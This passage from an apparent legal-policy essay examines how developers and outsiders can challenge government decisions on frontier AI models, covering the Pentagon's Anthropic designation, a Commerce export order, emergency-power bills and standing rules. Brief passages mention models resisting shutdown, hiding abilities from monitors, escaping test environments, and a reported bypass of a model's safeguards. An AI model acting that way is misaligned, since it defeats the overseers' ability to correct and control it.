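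A good lawyer would try to recast the complaint about the choice of tasks as an argument a judge will consider. If the notice never mentions Calder's 400 tasks, Calder can argue that the referee ignored important evidence, and an American court would probably send the decision back. The officials could then write two more pages of reasons and impose the same conditions, so Calder would still be unable to publish the weights despite winning the case.

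### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The fullest court test so far of a government's judgment of an AI model arose from a contract dispute. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

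This case is unusual in a discussion of safety regulators because the government objected to a developer's caution. It is still relevant because a public body had decided that people must stop using a model it considered too risky, and the courts had to decide how much of that judgment they could question.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Challenges under one of the statutes, section 4713 of Title 41, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court can hear them. Anthropic brought its challenge under the other statute, section 3252 of Title 10, in a federal trial court in California, along with its objections to the two announcements of 27 February.

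Anthropic asked both courts for interim relief, an order suspending a decision until the case is over. The California judge, Rita Lin, granted it on 26 March. The Washington court refused on 8 April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary and docket of the case, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military procurement during a war. They agreed to expedite the case and heard it on 19 May.

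Meanwhile the Pentagon was reviewing its decision. On 3 June, about two weeks after the hearing, it formally refused to change the decision, as MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026) reported. The unfinished review had put the case at risk, because a court can dismiss a challenge to a decision that isn't final. The government asked the judges not to dismiss it. Anthropic agreed that the court could still rule but, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026), complained that the government should have told it of the refusal sooner. The company then filed a second petition, the court joined it to the first, and written arguments continued until 3 August.

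#### The ruling in California

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without a trial, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a hearing before punishing it, violated section 3252, and acted arbitrarily.

Much of her reasoning was about the file. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated 2 March, three days after the announcements it was supposed to justify. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government didn't rebut this evidence and backed away from Michael's claim. The government also conceded that Claude was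 no riskier than any other "black box" model. The law required Hegseth to determine that nothing milder would work, but the file listed no milder measures that the Pentagon had considered, and no reason why the Pentagon's own tests of each new Claude model would fail to catch a hidden bias. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

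That left the government arguing that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had behaved in the press. Lin accepted that courts owe deference on national security and that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but not that it could brand a company a saboteur for criticizing it.

#### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an ongoing operation. The judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained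 AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

The two statutes have nearly the same purpose but define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it, while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Lin held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms didn't fit the section 3252 definition. Katsas held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, because the word doesn't always imply bad intent. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court looked at what a supplier does to a product, not why. Neither decision required deference to the Pentagon's reading of the law.

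The statutes don't explain why the judges also disagreed about free speech, since the same Constitution applies in both courts. Both courts started from the two years before the dispute. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints a passage in which Katsas notes that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's advocacy all that time and had even sought more business with the company. Katsas concluded that the refusal to sign, not the advocacy, had provoked the Pentagon. Lin thought the publicity had provoked it, because over the same two years the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions, praised Claude and given Anthropic a security clearance.

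The timing doesn't show whether the government acted because of the contract terms or because of Anthropic's speech, since the demand for new terms and the public row came within a few months of each other. Michael's memo doesn't settle the question either, because it lists both the contract terms and the "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as raising the risk. Much therefore depended on which side had the burden of proof. Lin, following precedents in her part of the country, required the government to show that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had kept quiet, and it couldn't. In Washington, Anthropic had to show that its speech had caused the exclusion.

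Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought section 4713 didn't authorize the designation, so she didn't need to reach the free-speech question. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress was concerned with threats like sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her worry about contractors seems to me only partly justified, since a buyer does need to know whether a weapon will work. But every major developer trains restrictions into its models. At the hearing Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that is true of its competitors too. On the majority's reading, little except the Secretary's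 own judgment stops him from designating any of these developers.

#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, partly on procedural grounds. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to reply before a designation, unless there is an urgent security reason to delay them. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the petition as saying that the majority excused the Pentagon's shortcomings because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If that is a fair summary, it is a bad rule for correcting errors, because the more determined an official is, the less he has to listen. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal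 question of broad significance. The court had not announced a decision by then.

For now, the win in California has freed Anthropic from the government-wide ban and from the order that stopped contractors doing any business with it, but it hasn't got Claude back into Pentagon work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as binding. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". When an agency can reach the same result under two laws, a developer has to win both cases. Legislators could prevent this by having one court hear every challenge to the same exclusion.

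The refusal of interim relief in April may have mattered more than the judgment. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. That period ended on 1 September, more than three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

### Suing over the rule itself

Anthropic's cases were about rulings on one company. A developer can also attack the rule, and if it wins, every other developer benefits.

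xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried this with a California law called AB 2013. Since 1 January 2026 the law has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in the state to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the state was forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the summary would give away trade secrets.

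American courts generally let a state make sellers disclose plain facts about their products, as with food labels, but they are much stricter about laws that compel other kinds of speech. The case therefore depends largely on whether listing datasets is more like listing ingredients or like being made to comment on a political controversy. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, finding that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but left the main question open.

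A win for xAI would matter beyond training data, because much AI regulation consists of duties to publish safety plans, test results and incident reports. If developers had a constitutional right not to publish them, outsiders would lose much of the evidence they need for any other kind of challenge.

Suits like this one are a poor way to find out whether a rule is sensible, because the judge decides whether California may demand the summary, not whether demanding it makes anyone safer. A suit against a rule made by an American agency, rather than by a legislature, is a better way, since the court can ask whether the agency had a reasoned basis for the rule. If Congress told an agency to set a computation threshold and the agency couldn't explain the number it chose, a developer could get the threshold struck down.

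In the EU, a developer that can't challenge a general rule directly may still challenge it when the Commission applies it. For instance, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a "delegated act", a kind of secondary law. A developer that the Commission later fined could argue in court that the change was unlawful, and if the judges agreed, they would refuse to apply it in that case. British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. They can at most declare it incompatible with human rights and leave Parliament to decide what to do.

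Like other appeals, these suits tend to challenge decisions for being too strict rather than too lax, since a lax threshold doesn't violate anyone's rights as obviously as a strict one can.

### A lawsuit against the life of a model

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and launched GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June 2026. That is six version numbers in 323 days, or about one every 54 days. Suppose the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027 and its developer releases new versions at that pace.

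- The developer sues in the General Court on the last possible day, 11 May 2027. The court's cases have recently taken about a year and a half on average, which puts the judgment in November 2028. By then the developer has released eleven newer versions.
- Whoever loses can appeal to the Court of Justice. If that takes another year and a half, the final answer comes in the summer of 2030, more than twenty versions after the model in question.
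- Had this been an American agency with a 60-day limit for suing, the developer would have had until 30 April 2027. The median federal appeal takes something like ten months, so a ruling might come around the end of February 2028, six versions late.

Anthropic's case in Washington was fast by these standards, but it took 200 days from petition to judgment, with the judges hurrying. A developer releasing at OpenAI's pace would put out nearly four versions in that time. By contrast, the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the courts didn't finally decide in Intel's favor until 2024.

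By the time a court rules, the decision may no longer matter to the developer. American courts dismiss a case as moot once nothing is left to decide, and EU courts require the company to have a continuing interest in the result. American courts may still hear a case if the same thing is likely to happen to the company again and such disputes always end before a court can rule. They are also wary of dismissing a case just because the agency has withdrawn its decision, since the agency could reinstate it. But the company has to persuade the court to continue, and it may decide that doing so isn't worth the money.

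Anthropic announced Mythos, a new and much stronger model, the day before the appeals court refused interim relief. The dispute carried on as before because Hegseth had excluded the company and all its products. A referee could deliberately keep a case from becoming outdated in the same way. If the notice to Calder applied its conditions to Heron 3 and to any later Calder model that reached the same score, a court could still usefully decide in 2029 whether the test was fair.

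## Emergency orders that take a model off the market

When a regulator orders a model off the market in an emergency, the developer has very little evidence to challenge and little time to challenge it. Officials who think a model is about to help somebody cause serious harm can't wait for complete evidence, and they may write their reasons later or not at all. If they don't describe their tests, other laboratories can't repeat them. The order may also end before a judge has read the filings. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days, and no court ever decided whether the department had the power to do so.

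### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, whose filters blocked most requests connected with hacking. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations to use in defending software against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report on the letter in News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*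 (Spencer Fane, 2026), written by lawyers for a customer that sued over the order. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce imposes this requirement through "is informed" letters, private notices to one company that take effect at once. It had regularly used them to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment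 to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

Officials explained the order separately, and their reasons are not quite consistent. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk of the models reaching foreign military intelligence, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, emphasized a different problem. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, an account that *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts with the company's. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs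 the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis. He also said that no other department had needed to review the letter.

Anyone checking the order needs to know whether the concern was a faulty safeguard or a foreign army's interest in the model, because a developer can repair a safeguard and show that the repair works, but can do nothing about the army's interest. Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic retrained a filter, so the safeguard was probably the actual concern, whatever the order's legal ground.

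Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company objected that it had received only verbal evidence, and argued that the reported weakness was narrow and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. It wrote that no developer can promise perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute.

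Anthropic's point that other models are equally capable is a good reason to lift the order if officials ask whether a model gives an adversary anything new, but it is irrelevant if they ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Commerce never explained which question it was asking. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks both approaches have serious arguments behind them, because a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late. But Commerce had published no standard linking test results to restrictions, so a reviewer couldn't have said whether Lutnick had misapplied his rule or had chosen a bad one.

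### How access came back

On 18 June several members of the House asked Lutnick for the legal authority, process and facts behind the order (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic's executives negotiated. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Fable stayed off the market. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to get this permission.

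On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's side of the settlement. The company's new filter stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

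According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, the order was probably a false alarm. But this is the company's account of the government's opinion, and the tests aren't public. A settlement produces no finding on whether the order was justified, so the next developer to receive such a letter will learn little from this case.

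*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce". Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government. His statement comes close to confirming the critics' charge that the framework is in effect a licensing system.

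### What a court could have reviewed

The legal case against the order appeared strong. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

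A control on the model's weights would have been easier to defend, because the weights are plainly technology. But customers never receive them, so Rozenshtein concludes that such a control would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce could argue that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that although engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

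The provisions Lutnick cited were also an awkward fit. The military intelligence regulation is tied to listed countries, but the letter covered Canadians as well as Russians. Under the U.S. Code, interim controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through a process with a public comment period, and it isn't clear that AI models had gone through that process.

The Export Control Reform Act rules out the ordinary kind of lawsuit against an agency, in which judges would decide for themselves whether "export" includes remote access. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the general law on how agencies must proceed and from the general right to challenge them in court, so the "arbitrary" or "capricious" test doesn't apply either.

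Companies have little room to challenge Commerce's export-control decisions in court. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle charges over 53 shipments, then sued over Commerce's view that a courier can be liable for helping an illegal export without knowing about it, and lost. Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, wrote for the appeals court in Washington that a company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, but must show that the department plainly broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. "Garden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough", and the claim is "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a last attempt that is unlikely to succeed. In another case that year, Katsas (2022), the judge who later wrote the September ruling against Anthropic, applied the same test to a Chinese textile company that Commerce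 had put on its export blacklist. The court refused to suspend the listing (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022).

Anthropic would probably have lost under this test. Rozenshtein doubts that remote use is an export, but he calls the legal framework "facially plausible", and a plausible reading is usually enough to defeat such a claim. The argument that rival models could do the same things is a dispute about facts, so it would have failed however well Anthropic proved it.

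Constitutional claims against an export order remain available. In August, a judge in California ruled for Anthropic on free speech and the lack of a hearing, but that judge had Michael's memo and a series of public attacks by officials as evidence, and Commerce's letter offered much less. Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, which might have helped to show a political motive, but he hadn't signed it. A company could also ignore the order and contest the fine at a hearing, at the risk of criminal prosecution. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains that the customer dropped its suit after access returned, so no court ruled on these arguments against the export order.

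### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must materially contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The private verification bodies that the bill would license would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

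The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order lasts 45 days at most. To extend the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding, with the facts and the main reasons, and issue a final order that lasts 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 more days and needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

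A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The developer sees everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the Secretary misses the deadline, the provisional order still expires, and no final order can replace it until there is a decision.

Commerce still judges its own decision at the hearing, though, and the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. The Secretary must consult the department's new head of AI security but can overrule that person. The written finding must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any.

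Until an order is final, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. After that, any lawsuit goes to the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days and applies the "arbitrary, capricious" test. Appeals go to the D.C. Circuit. Suing doesn't suspend the order. For the first 45 days, a developer would have even fewer arguments in court than it has under the export law, since it couldn't make FedEx's argument. In return, it would get a hearing where it can dispute the facts, which seems a good trade. The bill also makes any order that doesn't follow section 8 unenforceable and lets the developer sue over it, but it is unclear whether a developer could use that clause against a provisional order.

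Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. The public would see final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with a justification for anything the Secretary redacted.

Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. Lutnick's stated reason in the June letter was that the models might reach foreign military intelligence. To get around Section 8, a future Secretary could claim that this is a different kind of risk and keep using the export law. A judge might reject that claim, because the bill covers any action that rests on catastrophic risk "in whole or in substantial part". But the developer would have to sue and prove what the officials were really worried about.

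### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after a "covered incident". This means that a model has resisted a shutdown, hidden an ability from its monitors, pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, or, through unintended conduct, killed at least ten people or done $100 million of damage.

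This trigger is too late for some dangers, because a Secretary who learned that a model could help somebody black out a city would have to wait for an incident. It is too early for others, because AI agents often pursue unintended goals in small ways and the bill sets no minimum harm for that kind of incident. The main protection against overreaction is that the response must be proportionate. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so lawyers could argue over whether the summer's escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic would have qualified.

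A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would fail, the reverse of what happens under the FRONTIER Act. The company could go to the D.C. Circuit at any time in the first 60 days, much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order would have no expiry date, the bill gives the company no right to see reasons or evidence, and the required report to Congress has no deadline.

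It requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights and its operating data. This requirement is worth copying, and Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has nothing like it.

### The June order on the FRONTIER Act's clock

Suppose section 8 had been law in June, Lutnick had issued a provisional order without notice at the same hour, and Anthropic had applied the same day for a hearing and for the order to be lifted.

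| Date | What happened | What section 8 would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, day 0 | Lutnick's letter arrives. Anthropic switches off both models. | The order describes where the danger comes from, the preliminary basis, a timetable for compliance, the conditions for lifting it and any fix that would be enough. Lutnick explains in writing why he gave no notice, and promptly offers a chance to fix the problem. |
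| 15 June, day 3 | Reuters sees a copy of the letter. | Committees in both houses have the order and its basis by now. |
| 18 June, day 6 | House members ask for the legal authority and the facts. | No new deadline. |
| 22 June, day 10 | Talks continue. | Last day to ask for a hearing, had Anthropic waited. |
| 26 June, day 14 | Lutnick exempts some users of Mythos 5. | He has to grant or refuse Anthropic's application to lift the order, with written reasons. |
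| 30 June, day 18 | Lutnick withdraws the controls. | He publishes his decision and its basis, and tells the committees within seven days. |
| 12 July, day 30 | Both models have been back for 11 days. | Last day for a decision on the hearing. |
| 19 July, day 37 | | The provisional order ends, if the hearing decision came on the last day. A final order issued that day would run to 17 October, and a court could review it. |

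Both models would probably still have gone offline that Friday night, because the bill sets no minimum time for compliance. They might not have come back sooner either. Only one deadline that could have ended the order, on 26 June, fell before Lutnick withdrew it, and he could have refused to end it then.

Lutnick would have had to claim much more, however. He would have had to conclude, at least provisionally, that Fable or Mythos presented an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and then defend that conclusion at a hearing. If his evidence was as weak as Anthropic described, he might not have issued the order. Anthropic would also have negotiated from a better position, because it would have known from the first day what fix would be enough, and it would have been clear which of its promises went beyond that. The next developer could rely on the published decision, as could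 a critic who thought Commerce had given way too early.

Under the Kill Switch Act, Lutnick's Commerce Department would have had only a consulting role, and a weakness in a safeguard wouldn't have counted as an incident. But the bill doesn't stop Commerce from using the export law, so the department could have sent the same letter anyway.

### Reviewing an order while it stays in force

Officials have good reasons to dislike fast review. The few people who understand the threat would spend the first weeks of the emergency preparing for a hearing. Some of the evidence may come from intelligence sources, and section 8 requires the Secretary to show the developer the evidence relied on, with no exception for secrets. A Secretary might therefore leave out the best evidence and lose. A judge in a hurry might also lift the order on a model that then does terrible harm, and Hoefer points out that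 nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

Most of that last danger comes from suspending an order, and review doesn't require suspension. Both bills keep the order in force while the company argues. The review takes some officials' time, but it ends a mistaken order sooner. For evidence from spies, the bill could use security-cleared lawyers, as some British courts do.

Expiry dates are harder to defend in this way, because a model goes back on the market when the time runs out, even if the officials are right but slow. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's safeguards in less than three weeks in June, but finding out whether a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen could take longer than 45 days. "Adequate evidence" isn't a demanding standard, so a Secretary with a half-finished study could probably still issue a final order. Letting the Secretary ask a court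 for one short extension would be safer, though.

Endless renewal is probably the bigger risk. The export regulations that Lutnick used rested on emergency powers for most of the period from 2001 to 2018, because Congress had let the underlying statute lapse and successive presidents kept the rules in force by executive order. Section 8 doesn't limit the number of renewals, and the same officials would write every new finding. Requiring a judge's approval after the second renewal would at least add a reviewer who hadn't signed the first order.

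Leaving an order in place can also create risks. About 200 organisations, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for finding software weaknesses, according to Wingrove and Metz. While the model was unavailable, they lacked one of their best tools for keeping attackers out. Commerce evidently came to recognise this harm, because the first users Lutnick let back in were cyber defenders and companies that run critical infrastructure. A reviewer can also plan to restore access in steps, as long as the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can cut people off again.

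Neither bill does much to correct a Secretary who should issue an order but doesn't. Only the company under an order can ask for a hearing or reconsideration. A licensed verification body can warn the Secretary that a model is about to cause a catastrophe, but section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to give reasons for leaving the model on sale.

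## Complaints, lawsuits and comments from people other than the developer

If the imaginary referee had let Calder Labs publish Heron 3's weights, Calder would have had no reason to appeal. A hospital might have had one, since hackers could then have used the model to attack its computers. But the hospital would probably not have heard about the decision, and if it had sued, a judge would probably have refused to hear the case until an attack had happened.

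### Who may sue over an approval

American federal courts hear a case only if the person bringing it has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete harm that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. The Supreme Court applied this test to a safety decision in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration had loosened its conditions on the abortion drug mifepristone in 2016 and 2021, and doctors who oppose abortion sued, arguing that the agency had underestimated the risks. They didn't take or prescribe the drug, but thought they might have to treat women with complications, and their associations had spent money studying it. The justices unanimously held that this wasn't enough, so they never considered whether the FDA was right about safety. They also rejected the argument that somebody must have standing to sue, and wrote that if nobody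 does, the matter is left to the political process.

People whom a product might hurt do a little better in court. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued the federal car-safety regulator over a standard for tyre-pressure monitors that it thought too weak. In 2007 the appeals court in Washington asked the group to show that the standard substantially increased its members' risk and that, with that increase, they faced a substantial probability of harm. The group couldn't, and the court dismissed the case. A lawsuit over a danger from AI could easily fail the same test. If a model raises every American's chance of dying this year by one in a million, it will kill about 340 people on average, but none of them could show in advance that they faced a substantial probability of harm.

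A large membership may help a group establish its right to sue. In 2006 the same court let an environmental group challenge exemptions for a fumigant that damages the ozone layer, because an expert estimated that two to four of its nearly half a million members would get skin cancer as a result. In 2009, in a case about national forests, the Supreme Court ruled that a statistical likelihood of harm to some unnamed member wasn't enough, so it isn't clear how far this argument still works.

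EU law has a similar obstacle. A private party can challenge a decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them "directly and individually". The Court of Justice set the test in 1963, when Plaumann, a Hamburg clementine importer, wanted to sue over the Commission's refusal to let Germany cut the import duty. The court rejected the case because anyone could start importing clementines. Since 2009, direct concern has been enough to challenge some general rules, but not a decision about one developer. The more people a danger threatens, the harder the test makes it for any of them to sue. In 2021 the court used it to reject a case brought by families from several countries who thought the EU's climate targets were too weak, because climate change affects everyone and so did not affect them individually.

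British courts require only that a challenger have a "sufficient interest" in the decision, which campaign groups can often show. In AI, however, these groups have as little to challenge as developers do.

### When officials do nothing

A developer doesn't need a licence to release a frontier model in the United States, Britain or the EU, so many dangers that a regulator or evaluator misses won't involve an approval, and there may be no decision to challenge.

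American courts usually won't review a regulator's decision not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs that it had never approved for executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review a refusal to enforce, because an agency can't pursue every violation and knows better than a court which ones matter. The presumption doesn't apply if a statute tells the agency when it must act. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a dangerous model but wouldn't require it, so courts probably couldn't review a refusal.

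There are several ways round these obstacles, and each depends on what the legislature wrote.

A court can order an American agency to do something that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In 2004 the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that the law requires. A court could therefore enforce a duty to finish testing each covered model within 60 days, but not a general duty to protect the public from dangerous models. In the EU, an outsider can ask an institution to act, wait two months and then sue. But private parties can do this only for measures that the institution should have addressed to them, or that concern them directly and individually, which is the test that the clementine importer failed.

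An outsider can also petition an American agency to make a rule, and courts will review a refusal. Environmental groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused, partly because it thought it lacked the power. Several states joined the groups in suing, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the agency did have the power and had to base its reasons on the statute. Massachusetts had standing to sue because it was losing coastline, and the justices gave it some extra latitude as a state, which is why state attorneys general often lead such cases. But in 2023 the court held that Texas lacked standing to sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

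Congress can give people the right to sue, as the Clean Air Act does for anyone who thinks the Environmental Protection Agency has failed to carry out a compulsory duty. They must still show a concrete harm. Congress can't waive that requirement, but it can make a harm easier to show. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue because they hadn't received information about a lobbying group's spending that a law entitled them to. If a statute required an AI safety regulator or evaluator to publish its test results, people might therefore be able to sue when it didn't.

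Under the EU's data-protection law, people can complain to a regulator about the misuse of their data, and can sue the regulator if it hasn't updated them on the complaint within three months. A single complaint can lead a court to strike down a rule. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. The regulator rejected his complaint, and he sued. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission decision that had allowed thousands of companies to make such transfers.

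Governments have been slower to give people rights of this kind over AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that a person can invoke. The study draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but includes a disclaimer that it creates no enforceable rights. The state is already required to keep track of its own AI systems, while the AI-specific protections for people who want to challenge a result are still advisory. The detailed findings cover one state and only AI that the government itself uses, but Executive Order 14409 contains the same kind of disclaimer.

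### The Commission's complaint routes

The European Commission now has two complaint routes for outsiders and an anonymous reporting tool for insiders. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the newer complaint route, and *PPC Land*, a trade publication, compared the official documents in August.

| | General complaints tool | Channel for downstream providers |
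|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any person or organisation | Companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model |
| What it covers | AI systems whose maker also made the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI inside very large platforms and search engines | Model developers' duties on documentation, copyright, summaries of training data, incident reports, cybersecurity, and testing for and reducing systemic risks |
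| What the complaint must contain | The country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the breach | Why the complainant qualifies, the reasons for the complaint, and enough information to assess it. Supporting documents are welcome. |
| Must complainants give their names? | Yes | Yes |
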